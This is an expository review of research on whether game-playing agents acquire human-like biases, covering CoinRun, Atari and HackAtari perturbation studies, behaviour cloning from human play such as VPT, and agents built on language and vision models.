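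A person might hoard keys too, so that behaviour alone could pass for human. But the game, like many others, shows the keys a player holds as small icons in the top right corner, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of a level trying to reach them with a chest still unopened. It seems to have taken the icons for more keys. This makes its behaviour less likely to pass for human, because people who have played a few games recognise a row of icons at the edge of the screen as an inventory.

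### Whether "go right" is a human-like bias

People who play platform games also tend to head right, and the *CoinRun* agent keeps doing so when it no longer brings reward. Going right therefore appears to meet both conditions for a human-like bias.

A thought experiment counts against this. Suppose someone mirrors every training level, so that the coin is on the left, and swaps the left and right buttons. A network with random weights would face the same learning problem as before and would learn to run left just as quickly. A person with some experience of platform games would probably run right first, because they already expect the goal to be there, an expectation the agent could only acquire from the game itself.

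A person and the agent would probably also behave differently if the coin were in plain view halfway through a level. Most people would take it, since coins are worth having in nearly every game that includes them. The agent might not, because it has learned which direction to go but not why.

"Go right" is thus better described as a regularity of these levels that people also know. But people may have learned it from games too, in which case the designer's convention caused both habits. An agent trained on many games with this convention could come to share the expectation with people without ever seeing human data. However, *CoinRun* gives little reason to assume that an agent that moves like a player also shares the player's other expectations.

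### The difficulty settings of Atari games

*CoinRun* imitates commercial games, while the games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, were commercial games themselves. Many came with switches for choosing harder or different versions. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) used all 72 versions of three of these games, so the game designers, rather than the researchers, had decided what should vary.

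*Space Invaders* has 32 versions, which combine five changes: a wider cannon that is easier to hit, moving shields, zigzagging bombs, faster bombs and invisible invaders. *Breakout* has 24 versions, which vary the width of the paddle, the scoring rules and extras such as catching the ball. *Freeway*, in which a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic, has 16.

The researchers first trained agents from scratch on each version for 200 million steps. Nearly every change the designers had introduced affected how well the agents learned, but the effects did not consistently match what one would expect of people. Making the invaders invisible changed the agents' scores a great deal, but making the *Breakout* wall invisible barely changed them, even though it forces a person to remember where the bricks are. *Freeway*'s difficulty switch, which determines whether a car knocks the chicken back one lane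 or all the way to the kerb, had no clear effect on learning.

In "Timed Breakout", the ball and bricks behave as usual, but the screen shows the seconds elapsed in place of the score. Agents trained on this version played it surprisingly badly, sometimes worse than agents trained on the basic game. The different display may have interfered with learning, but the scoring rules also differ, and Rusu and colleagues do not isolate the cause.

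They also tested agents trained on each basic game on all its other versions, without further training. These agents kept some of their skill, especially in *Breakout*, but usually scored below agents trained on that version. Combined changes had effects that were not predictable from the separate changes. Another 10 million steps of training on the new version, a twentieth of the original amount, improved results in most cases.

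Several game manuals advise players to start with the basic version, but this was often not the best starting point for the agents. Agents trained first on a well-chosen different version of the same game did better on average, reaching a median of over 40% of the specialists' scores. The designers had arranged the versions for people, who can apply an idea such as "dodge the bombs" from one version to the next. What a network transfers depends on what its weights encoded during training, so a version with similar bombs and shields may prepare it better than an easier one.

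The study included no human players, so it relies on the designers' judgement of what people find hard. It also reports the three best agents from a search over training settings, which probably inflates the scores. Most versions are harder than the basic game, so a lower score on one of them could mean that the agent relied on a shortcut or only that the task is harder.

### Making the games easier

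In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) dealt with this ambiguity by making games easier, since an agent that has learned the task should do at least as well on an easier version. The games' source code isn't public, so they changed numbers in the console's memory while the games were running. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations of 33 games.

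*Pong* is the clearest case. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that agents use it this way. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that affect an agent's choice, mark the ball and both paddles, so a viewer could easily conclude that the agent watches the game as a person would.

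To break the link between the ball and the opponent's paddle, the researchers found the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever its value meant that the ball was heading towards the agent, they overwrote the opponent's vertical position with the previous one. The opponent then stands still until the agent returns the ball, a change that a person can ignore completely.

*Pong* scores run from −21 to 21. The score of an agent trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, fell from 18 to −15. Scores also fell sharply for agents of the DQN family, which learn to predict the reward that follows each action and pick the action with the highest prediction. IMPALA, which uses a larger network and collects experience from many games in parallel, fell only from 9 to 6. The shortcut was available to every agent, but IMPALA depended on it less than the others did.

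The researchers also had people play 15 games with one variation each. They recruited players online and analysed 128 of the 160 who completed the study. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. Some of the average scores were as follows:

| Game | Variation | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | Opponent stands still as the ball approaches the player | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
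| *Freeway* | All cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| *Boxing* | The player's figure turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| *Kangaroo* | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | Shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| *Asterix* | The player becomes Obelix | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 1,358 → 20,384 |
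| *Ms. Pac-Man* | Different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in a bank-robbing game with extra police cars and clearly worse in the new *Ms. Pac-Man* maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the other agents generally lost more.

These percentages use a measure that subtracts the score of a randomly acting program:

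change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] ÷ |old score − old random score|

In *Pong*, the random score is about −20.6 in both versions. PPO falls from 38.6 points above random to 5.6, a loss of 85%. People rise from 5.4 points above random to 8.4, a gain of 55% but only three points. These percentages measure how each player's performance changed, not who plays better. On the altered game, IMPALA still beat people easily, and people were only three points ahead of PPO. In *Asterix*, the random program's score rose ninefold, so each object in the variation is probably worth more, and some of the people's gain may come from that.

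The comparison also favours people in several ways. They played the variation last, after half an hour of practice, and could keep learning as they played, while the agents' weights were frozen. A sample instruction page for *Freeway* told players that all the cars had stopped. These advantages make the size of the gap between people and agents hard to judge, but they would not explain why an agent's score in *Boxing* falls from 99 to about zero when its figure changes colour.

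In *Kangaroo*, the player is a mother kangaroo who climbs towards her captive joey and scores by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. PPO earned over 13,000 points in the original game and nothing once the monkeys were removed. People scored five times as much without the monkeys as with them. The original game gave points for punches, so the agents learned what it rewarded. Blüml and colleagues consider the agents misaligned because they put fighting before the rescue, but the idea that the joey matters most comes from the story and pictures, which are meant for people, while an agent trained only on reward learns from the points alone.

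### What object representations repair

People see a game as a set of objects, so it seems natural to give agents objects too. Blüml and colleagues tested several agents whose input was the objects on the screen instead of the full image. Some agents received masks that blank out the background, and others received a list of object types and positions.

Masks largely solved the problem of colour. An agent with simple masks scored 96 in *Boxing* whether or not its figure was red. In *Breakout*, making the ball and paddle red cut PPO's score from 391 to 4, while the masked agent's score fell from 259 to 256. Masks also helped in *Pong*, where the scores of two masked agents fell only to 12 against the motionless opponent.

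Object-based agents coped less well with changes to how a game works. Two masked agents that crossed the road in *Freeway* 33 times in normal traffic never crossed it when the cars stood still, and PPO did better using the full image. No object-based agent scored anything in *Kangaroo* without enemies. SCoBots, which choose actions with a decision tree over relations between objects, did best, losing less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Even an agent with a perfect list of objects can base its moves on the wrong one, for example by inferring the ball's position from the opponent's paddle.

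The way an agent receives positions turns out to matter a great deal. With ordinary screen coordinates, a prize just to the player's right is a different input at every place on the screen, and the agent has to learn the same response again and again. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, subtracted the player's position from that of every object:

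relative position = object's position − player's position

On HackAtari variations, an agent with a transformer network lost 30% of its performance when given screen coordinates and 4% when given relative ones. For a simpler network, the loss shrank from 62% to 7%. When the researchers shifted the whole picture, a pixel-based agent lost 88% and the transformer with relative coordinates lost about 1%. The transformer lost so little because relative coordinates are calculated by subtracting the player's position from each object's, and a shift moves both by the same amount.

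The pixel-based agent lost only 7% on the HackAtari variations in this study, so relative coordinates had little advantage over plain pixels there. This result is compatible with the collapses of 2025 because the selection of variations and the measure were different.

Derstroff and colleagues justify measuring positions relative to the agent partly by the way people play, which is to focus on their own character. The researchers therefore built in this human-like expectation, as EMPA's programmers did with theirs, and the agent did not learn it from the games. They also had to choose the reference object by hand. In a simple chasing game, an agent given positions relative to itself caught its target about 22 times per round, compared with between one and two times when positions were relative to a fixed landmark. Their method also assumes perfect object detection.

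### One version of each game

Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons, and that reward will not produce real understanding without suitable biases and tests. They recommend building more human-like biases into agents. Their results support the first claim well for *Pong*, where they altered the suspected cue itself. For many other games, they show that some of the agent's behaviour depended on a detail that people can do without, but they don't identify the detail.

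The claim about reward is too broad for the evidence. All the agents trained on one fixed version of each game. In *Pong* as Atari sold it, the opponent's paddle always follows the ball, so more play would never penalise an agent for relying on that pattern. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of reward from the effect of an unvarying game. The *CoinRun* results, where a few odd levels were enough to redirect most agents, suggest that the lack of variety explains much of the problem.

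Until recently, varying Atari games during training was awkward because researchers first had to find the right memory cells. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrote more than 45 of the games as code that anyone can edit. The new versions run fast enough for an agent to play 100 million steps from pixels in under an hour on one graphics processor. Agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games did worse on most modified versions, even simpler ones. In *Kangaroo*, these agents found the same shortcut as agents that play the original, so a quirk of the old console is unlikely to be the cause.

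Delfosse and colleagues propose using the same tools to vary colours, objects and rules during training, but they trained their own agents only on the unmodified games. Such training would need some care because, as they point out, a modification can change the objective or the best strategy, and a lower score is then weak evidence of shortcuts. For example, an agent trained on a version of *Kangaroo* without monkeys learns to climb to the joey partly because that version removes the points for doing anything else.

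## Agents that learn from recordings of human play

The agents that stayed to punch monkeys in *Kangaroo* learned only from the score. An agent that learns from recordings of people playing can also copy moves that earn no points, such as taking a detour or trying a locked door.

### Matching the players

Behaviour cloning takes recorded pairs of an observation o and the player's action a, and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

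L(θ) = −(average of log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs)

The loss is small when the network assigns a high probability, π(a | o), to the player's action, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Suppose 70% of recorded *Door Key* players go to the key first and 30% try the door first. If the clone goes to the key with probability q, its loss on this choice is:

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

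The slope of this curve, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.7, where the loss is 0.61. A clone with q = 0.99 would have a loss of 1.39, because it would give a probability of only 0.01 to what three in ten players did. The best possible clone therefore goes to the key 70% of the time, as the players did.

An agent trained on reward settles on whichever choice brings more reward. Suppose the limit is 100 steps, and the game ends at step 20 if the agent goes to the key first and at step 30 if it tries the door first. The rewards are then 0.82 and 0.73. If the agent goes to the key first with probability q, its average reward is 0.73 + 0.09q, which is highest at q = 1. If a new layout made it better to try the door first, further training on reward would reverse the agent's choice, while further cloning of the same recordings would leave the cloned agent's rate at 70%.

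This makes cloning the most direct way to give an agent a human-like bias, but the clone matches the population as a whole and may not match any individual player. If 70 of 100 players always go to the key and the other 30 always try the door, the clone will choose between the two at random in each game, even though no player varies their choice.

### Labelling 70,000 hours of *Minecraft*

Cloning requires the players' actions, and most video of people playing games shows only the screen. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, found a way round this at OpenAI for *Minecraft*, a game in which players gather materials and build things in a world made of blocks. They proceeded in four steps:

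1. They paid contractors to play while software recorded every key press and mouse movement.
2. They trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings. This is a network that looks at a stretch of video and works out which action the player took at each moment.
3. They collected about 270,000 hours of *Minecraft* video from the web and filtered out other game modes and pictures with logos or players' faces on top, which left about 70,000 hours.
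4. The inverse dynamics model labelled this video with actions, and a second network with half a billion weights cloned them.

The labelling is much easier than the cloning because the inverse dynamics model also sees what happened next. If the view rises and drops back, the player jumped. The clone has to predict the jump from earlier frames alone, which means guessing what the player wants. The curiosity-driven agent of Pathak and colleagues contained a small inverse model of the same kind, trained on its own moves. OpenAI's model got 90.6% of key presses right on recordings it had not trained on, and needed about a hundredth of the data that a clone would. (*NitroGen*, a later project, skips the guessing by using videos that display the player's controller on the screen.)

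Without any reward, the clone learned to chop down trees, make planks, swim, hunt animals and take items from village chests. It also learned "pillar jumping", a trick players use to climb by jumping and placing a block underneath themselves. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the human contractors made 5.44.

Baker and colleagues then trained the clone further on narrower sets of recordings. After training on recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a simple house, it made 213 times as many crafting tables as before and began to make stone tools. When it was trained instead on web videos of people starting a new world, it made 2.5 times as many tables as before and did nothing new. The game was the same throughout, so the difference must come from the recordings. Their quality may explain part of it, because the contractors' actions were known and the web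 players' actions were inferred.

Finally, the researchers added a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. An agent that started from random weights never learned to collect logs reliably. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and an agent choosing at random whether to attack would do that once in 2⁶⁰ attempts. An agent that started from the clone made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of ten-minute games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of games and a diamond pickaxe in 12%.

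During this stage, the agent was also penalized for drifting away from the clone, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Without the penalty, progress stalled at the simplest items, probably because the agent lost copied skills before they began to earn rewards. Because the penalty preserves human habits whether or not *Minecraft* rewards them, it also makes the finished agent hard to interpret as evidence about the game. Starting from human recordings remains common. *Player-1* (2026) follows this step with training on synthetic experience, which raised success on a *Minecraft* benchmark from 10.5% to 38.3%.

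### Copying the action but not its cause

An agent trained to imitate players can match their actions while responding to something they ignored. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. A second network of the same design, trained on the same images with the dashboard covered, drives well because it had only the road to learn from.

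The recordings don't expose this mistake because the wrong rule almost always matches what the driver does. In 100 frames of driving, for example, a pedestrian might be in the road from frame 41 to frame 50. The driver brakes in those ten frames, and the light, which lags by one frame, is on from frame 42 to frame 51. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in frames 41 and 51, so it predicts the driver correctly 98% of the time. When the network drives by itself, the light is off at the start, so the network never brakes and the light never comes on.

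De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in Atari games by printing the previous action as a number on the screen. In *Pong*, clones that could see the number predicted unseen demonstrations better than clones that couldn't, but played worse. The demonstrations came from programs rather than people. An earlier study that de Haan and colleagues cite found the same problem with driving in *Grand Theft Auto V*. A clone that knew the car's recent path made better predictions than one that didn't, but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

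To fix this, they train one network that can act with any subset of the cues hidden, let it play with different subsets hidden, and keep the choice that earns the most reward. Playing creates situations missing from the recordings, in which the light is off and the pedestrian is there. These situations separate the cues for a clone, as distinguishing levels do for a reward-trained agent.

More data and larger networks may also help. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained clones with 150 million to 1.2 billion weights on recordings of experienced players in more than 40 games, including *Doom*, *Quake* and *Need for Speed*. The full collection contains over 8,300 hours of recordings.

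They first reduced the brake light example to two on-off signals, one for the obstacle and one for the light, plus three channels of noise. They measured how much more likely a network was to brake when only the obstacle was present than when only the light was on. A purely linear network could have represented the right rule but made no progress towards it. Networks with non-linear layers learned to brake for the obstacle, and deeper ones learned faster.

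In the real games, the cue that might mislead the clone is its own past actions. Yue and colleagues chose to include these in its input because the result looks more human: people hold a direction for seconds at a time, while a clone that sees only the screen acts continuously. But a clone that knows the last action can do well by repeating it. To measure this, the researchers replaced some of the frames in a recording with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the actions alone, and calculated the KL divergence between the clone's predictions before and after:

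score = sum of KL(prediction from original frames, prediction from swapped frames)

A clone that only repeats its previous actions would barely change its output after the swap and would score near zero. Scores rose with network size and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset, 30 million frames. They also kept rising after further training had begun to worsen predictions on new recordings, so how much a clone relies on the picture is partly separate from how well it predicts.

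The name "causal reasoning" overstates what this score measures. The score shows that the clone uses the picture, but not which part of it. A clone that braked in response to a dashboard light could also score well, because its predictions would change when the frames changed.

In one *Quake* maze, the player has to press three red buttons to open a door. A well-trained clone pressed all three in about 20% of trials, and in about 80% when it also received the instruction "press the red button". Yue and colleagues explain that many of the recorded players hit the buttons while turning round, so a press hardly stands out from ordinary movement. Each condition had only five runs, so the percentages probably mean one success without the instruction and four with it. Still, the low rate without the instruction is consistent with the loss function, which counts a missed button as one small error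 among thousands of frames, even though missing a button leaves the door shut.

In some cases, no amount of data fixes causal confusion. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call it a "standing hazard" of imitation learning and prove a theorem about one form of it. In their setup, a small network learns to correct a robot's existing controller by predicting the difference between a human operator's action and the controller's. If the network receives the controller's action as input, it can cancel that action exactly, which leaves it with the same task as cloning the operator from scratch. More data can't correct this, because the cancellation is part of a perfect solution. The brake-light rule, by contrast, fails in two frames out of a hundred, so a larger network with more examples can reduce its error by getting those two right.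 Scale should therefore help an agent cloned from game recordings only if the recordings contain enough moments when the false cue gives the wrong answer.

### Reward with and without human movements

In the studies so far, much else changed along with the recordings or the training method. Two studies come closer to a controlled comparison by training agents on the same task and reward, with and without a restriction to human movements. The tasks, which are not games, require a simulated hand to open a door, hammer in a nail, turn a pen to a given angle, or move a ball. Each task has 25 recordings of people controlling the hand remotely.

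*Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called macro action quantization (MAQ). The researchers cut 22 of the recordings for each task into overlapping segments of eight or nine consecutive actions. A network compresses each segment, together with the situation in which it began, into a list of numbers and replaces that list with the nearest entry in a codebook of 8 or 16 entries. A decoder learns to rebuild the segment from the entry and the situation. The agent then trains by reinforcement learning, but it can only choose a codebook entry. The decoder turns the entry into movements, the hand carries them all out, and the agent chooses again. The agent therefore learns from reward which segments to use, but only from a set derived from the recordings.

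They compared the agents' movements with the three remaining recordings by dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two sequences in time to line them up as closely as possible and then measures the distance that remains:

similarity = 1 − (agent's distance − human distance) ÷ (random agent's distance − human distance)

An agent scores 1 if it is as close to the recordings as people are to one another, 0 if it is as close as random movement, and below 0 if it is further away.

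*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) adds a second, finer codebook. Its agent, HiMAQ, picks a fine entry, which leads to the nearest coarse one. In both studies, judges also watched pairs of clips, one of a person and one of an agent, and tried to identify the person. If they couldn't tell the two apart, they would be wrong half the time.

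| Agent | Similarity | Tasks completed | Fooled 19 judges (2025) | Fooled 22 judges (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.16 | 11% | 24% | 24% |
| SAC, reward only | −0.49 | 19% | 19% | 18% |
| SAC with MAQ | 0.56 | 28% | 34% | 33% |
| SAC with HiMAQ | 0.63 | 32% | – | 34% |
| RLPD, reward and recordings | 0.10 | 68% | 24% | 25% |
| RLPD with MAQ | 0.56 | 52% | 39% | 37% |
| RLPD with HiMAQ | 0.62 | 61% | – | 43% |

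The similarity and completion figures are averages over the four tasks. Of the unrestricted agents here, only SAC learned from reward alone, and on average it moved less like a person than a random agent did. But SAC also failed most of the time, and failing to pick up the hammer, for example, is enough to make a hand's movement look unlike a person's.

Opening the door is a better test because two agents did it almost equally well. RLPD, which learns from reward and trains partly on the recordings, succeeded in 96% of attempts, and the version restricted to human segments succeeded in 93%. Their similarity scores were −0.06 and 0.76, respectively. The unrestricted agent pressed the handle with the back of its hand and pulled without gripping, while the restricted one gripped the handle and turned it. So access to human examples didn't make the unrestricted agent move like a person when it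 could earn the reward another way.

The judges' results need more caution. Luqman and colleagues drew their clips from each agent's five best runs out of 25, ranked partly by human-likeness, so the clips show the agents at their most convincing. If the trials were spread evenly, each agent had only about 53, and HiMAQ's six-point lead over MAQ with RLPD could easily be chance. When judges ranked clips against one another, MAQ with RLPD won 71% of its comparisons in the first study and 48% in the second. The second ranking left out the weaker agents, so the drop is weak evidence about the agent itself. The recordings also aren't perfect examples of human movement. One judge mistook a real person for a machine because the hand overshot its target and corrected itself twice. Luqman and colleagues attribute those movements to the remote control.

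In the hammering task, a human habit persisted even though it lowered the success rate. People took 451 steps on average to drive in the nail, but the task ends after 200. Unrestricted RLPD succeeded every time, often with one hard blow. The MAQ version tapped repeatedly, as people do, and succeeded in 56% of attempts, or 72% when Guo and colleagues extended the limit to 450 steps. It was slow in the way people are, and stayed slow throughout training even though the reward favoured speed. This meets the definition of a human-like bias, but rather trivially, because the agent had no fast segments to choose from.

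### The world and the people recorded in it

In these experiments, an environment designed around the human body did not by itself make agents move like humans. The hand is shaped like a person's, and the door handle and hammer are made for such hands, yet the agents found other ways to use them. The human-like movement came from the recordings. This supports treating biases from the environment separately from biases from the people recorded in it, at least for movement. It is weaker evidence about expectations such as "keys open doors", which these tasks don't test.

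In games, the two sources are harder to separate because players respond to the design. In the platform game that Dubey and colleagues redrew, a perfect clone of the people who saw the original pictures would nearly always reach the key before the door, while a clone of those who saw plain blocks would do so about 35% of the time. The rules are the same in both versions, and neither clone would start out knowing what a key is. The designer's drawing would still have shaped the first clone's behaviour, because the players it copied understood the drawing.

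## Agents built on language and vision models

A cloned agent copies what players did in recordings of a game, whereas a language model learns to copy what people have written, which is much broader and includes a great deal about keys, doors and video games. An agent built on such a model may therefore start a game already expecting a key to open a door.

### How a model gets expectations from text and pictures

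A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It minimises the same cross-entropy loss as a cloned agent, with the text so far as the observation and the writer's next token as the action. Suppose the training text contains 100 stories in which someone with a key comes to a locked door, and in 95 of them the person tries the key. The model that best predicts these stories gives "tries the key" a probability of 0.95. If a prompt later describes a grid with a key and a locked door, the same weights make fetching the key a likely continuation, although the model has never received a reward in that game.

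A vision-language model also trains on images paired with text, so a drawing of a key can bring up the same associations as the word. The text includes game manuals, walkthroughs and arguments over strategy. A pretrained model can learn from these that a platform level usually ends on the right, which the *CoinRun* agent had to learn by playing.

Masking, which Dubey and colleagues used with people, can also test whether a model uses such expectations:

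effect of the cue = score with the original cue − score with the cue masked

A positive difference means the cue helped the model, and a negative one means it misled the model. A difference near zero is harder to interpret, because the model may ignore the cue, the cue may be unrelated to the rules, or the model may play so badly that hiding the cue can hardly make it play worse.

### Redrawing the key for an observer

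In one such test, the agent that plays never sees the pictures. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*, Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues (2026) trained agents on *Door Key* and on a simulated robot task. These agents store their past experiences in a replay buffer and learn from each one several times. A standard method, prioritised experience replay, more often chooses the experiences for which the agent's prediction of reward was most wrong.

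The researchers added a vision-language model with a billion weights as an observer. It watches clips of 32 frames and answers yes or no to whether the clip shows the agent achieving a goal or a step towards one. The prompt doesn't mention keys or doors. The answer then changes how often the agent relearns from that clip:

priority = (1 for yes, 0 for no) × size of the prediction error

If two experiences each have an error of 0.1 but only one belongs to a clip in which the agent picks up the key, that one gets a priority of 0.1 and the other gets 0. The method still draws at least half of each training batch at random to limit the damage from wrong answers.

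On the largest grid, 16 by 16 tiles, DQN-type agents succeeded 100% of the time with the observer, 80% with standard prioritised replay and 24% with random replay. The observer's mistakes also suggest that it treats keys and doors as people do. It wrongly reported success in 185 of 2,000 clips, but 137 of these showed the agent reaching an intermediate step, such as picking up the key or opening the door. In the one episode that Sharony and colleagues traced, the agent's own value estimates were flat early in training and rose at these same events only after long training on reward.

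The researchers then redrew the frames shown to the observer, leaving the rules and the agent's own input unchanged. In a misleading version, they swapped the drawings, so that a key might look like lava or a door like a box. In an abstract version, they replaced every object with a high-contrast pattern. Both versions slowed learning, lowered the final success rate and made the results vary more between runs. With abstract patterns, performance fell to the level of standard prioritised replay. The benefit therefore depended on the observer recognising the objects.

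People had more trouble with misleading pictures than with plain blocks, but here only the abstract patterns removed the whole benefit. One likely reason is that a misled person walks into the spikes, while a misled observer only leads the agent to learn from less useful experiences, and random draws limit even that effect. The patterns may also have hidden more than the objects' meanings, because a small vision model may have trouble interpreting anything on a screen full of noise, including where the agent is. Plain coloured blocks would have tested the effect of the objects' meanings more narrowly.

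### Games described in words

An agent can learn as much about a game from the names of its objects as from pictures. For *TextAtari*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) turned 23 Atari games into text by reading positions, scores and other values from the console's memory and inserting them into sentences. In the "Obscured" condition, a program replaced nouns such as "ghost", "paddle" and "asteroid" with "item" and left everything else unchanged, including coordinates and colours. Three models with 7 to 8 billion weights played each game for 1,000 steps, with five random seeds.

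The results for this condition are in charts in the appendix, and the main findings don't include a conclusion about it. Two features of the design would make any conclusion uncertain. The prompt still began with a description of the game and its goal, so a model could often work out which item was the ghost. Replacing every noun with the same word also removes the distinction between kinds of object, as well as their meaning. If the ball and the paddle are both "items", the model has to tell them apart by position or colour, whereas the people who saw Dubey and colleagues' coloured blocks could still tell one kind of object from another.

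The models also scored below 10% of human performance in more than 90% of the scenarios, which leaves little room for masking to lower the score. Adding a page from the game's manual or a record of expert play helped much more consistently, with average gains of over 100%. These were small models even in 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's best models would play.

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared real and nonsense names more directly in a text adventure called *Hero's Journey*. A warrior has to defeat a guardian, and an unstated rule determines the right weapon from the guardian's class and role. In one task, a ranger adds 2 to the required size and a berserker adds 1, so a guardian who is both needs a weapon of size 3. The model reads records of earlier adventures that contain enough information to work out the rule, then has to travel, buy the weapon and fight.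 In other tasks, the hidden rule determines which extra step the warrior must take, and when.

The score is the success rate multiplied by a measure of efficiency:

efficiency = (tries allowed ÷ tries used − 1) ÷ (tries allowed − 1)

With five tries allowed, a model scores 1 if it succeeds on the first, about 0.17 if it succeeds on the third, and 0 if it needs all five. Trying every weapon in turn therefore earns a low score.

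Zheng and colleagues ran the same tasks with ordinary fantasy names, such as "dragon-blooded", and with meaningless ones, such as "krev_A". GPT-5.4-mini did equally well with both. So did Qwen3.5-27B on the tasks about extra steps, but on the weapon tasks it scored 0.126 higher with the meaningless names. The researchers call this a small advantage, though Qwen's average on those tasks was only about 0.32.

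The rules in *Hero's Journey* are deliberately unrelated to the names, so a large enemy may need a small weapon. A model that expects a large weapon to help has to unlearn that expectation. The result is therefore a poor test of whether models have expectations about swords and dragons, but it shows that GPT-5.4-mini could set aside any it had when the records contradicted them. The names carry no useful information, whereas masking the key in *Door Key* would remove some.

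Names were not the main difficulty. Seven people who tried the tasks averaged about 0.64, compared with 0.51 for the best model, and were also much better at stating the rule.

### Familiar rules turned round

A model can also keep using a familiar meaning after the prompt specifies a different one. Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, calls this semantic fixation and tests it by reversing the usual masking design, keeping the picture the same and changing the rule.

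The test uses finished boards from noughts and crosses, Connect Four, Reversi, and Dots and Boxes. In noughts and crosses, for instance, the player with three in a row wins under the standard rule and loses under the inverse rule. Each prompt includes the rule that applies and a question about who won or who lost. The test excludes draws, so guessing would be right half the time.

Fourteen vision-language models averaged 67.1% under the standard rules and 52.5% under the inverse ones. All but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse under the inverse rules. The inverse-rule average is close to chance, but some models made systematic errors. Molmo2-4B was right only 22% of the time in inverse Reversi, well below chance, so it must often have applied the familiar rule.

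Alam then masked the words "winner" and "loser". In one version of the prompt, a player with fewer pieces "is KAP" and the other "is POM", and the question is who is KAP. Another version adds that KAP means a favourable outcome and POM an unfavourable one. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

| Wording of the question | Standard rule | Inverse rule | Standard rule, with step-by-step reasoning | Inverse rule, with step-by-step reasoning |
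|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Winner" and "loser" | 67.1 | 52.5 | 85.0 | 74.1 |
| Meaningless tags | 65.4 | 63.1 | 84.8 | 84.1 |
| Tags defined as favourable or unfavourable | 66.2 | 53.5 | 85.5 | 77.3 |

Using meaningless tags almost eliminated the gap, so the models could apply the inverse rule to the same boards. Defining the tags as good and bad brought the gap back, even though the words "winner" and "loser" were still absent. The models evidently associate three in a row with something good, regardless of the label in the prompt. Reasoning step by step made them more accurate overall but did not remove the gap.

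Changing the pictures had much less effect. When Alam replaced the players' usual symbols with random letters, accuracy was 67.8% under the standard rules and 54.9% under the inverse ones. A similar gap appeared when the model received the board as text. The bias therefore depended mainly on the words, and masking the drawing would have missed it.

Further training on one rule improved a model's performance on that rule but worsened it on the opposite rule. Training on both rules improved performance on both, much as more varied levels helped in *CoinRun*.

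People have a similar habit, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect, of sticking with a familiar solution when another would work as well or better. The models' mistakes may therefore be fairly human-like in kind. Their persistence is harder to compare, because the players in Dubey and colleagues' study could learn from dying, while the models answered one question at a time and got no feedback.

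### Recognising Mario and playing Mario

Familiar cues are mostly reliable in ordinary commercial games, so a pretrained model should have an advantage over a network with random weights. *Odysseus* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in *Super Mario Land*, a platform game. At each turn, a vision-language model receives the current picture and a prompt that explains the game. It describes what it sees, reasons about what to do, and names one or two buttons to press. The reward is the distance Mario moves forward.

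The researchers compared learning speed on one stretch of the first level, where Mario has to jump over a tall pipe while two enemies approach, then cope with gaps and more enemies. They fine-tuned the pretrained model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with reinforcement learning and trained a convolutional network from scratch on the same task. The network learned slowly when it could use all 22 possible button combinations. It did much better when limited to 8 combinations that the researchers had picked to resemble human play. The pretrained model reached a similar best result without that limit, using about half as many samples.

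Part of the pretrained model's advantage thus seems to be knowledge of which buttons are useful. A programmer can supply some of this by hand, as the shorter list shows. The estimate of twice as many samples comes from a single stretch of one level, with as few as two runs per method. The training methods also differed. When the researchers trained the pretrained model, they discarded experiences that turned out worse than expected, but they compared it with a network trained by ordinary PPO. The sample counts, which measure experience in the game, also leave out computing, and a model with 8 billion weights needs far more of it per move.

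Prior knowledge was not enough to play well. The table shows how far Mario got on average in the five training levels. A complete level is about 2,316 units long.

| Model | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 270 |
| GPT-5.4 | 310 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 348 |
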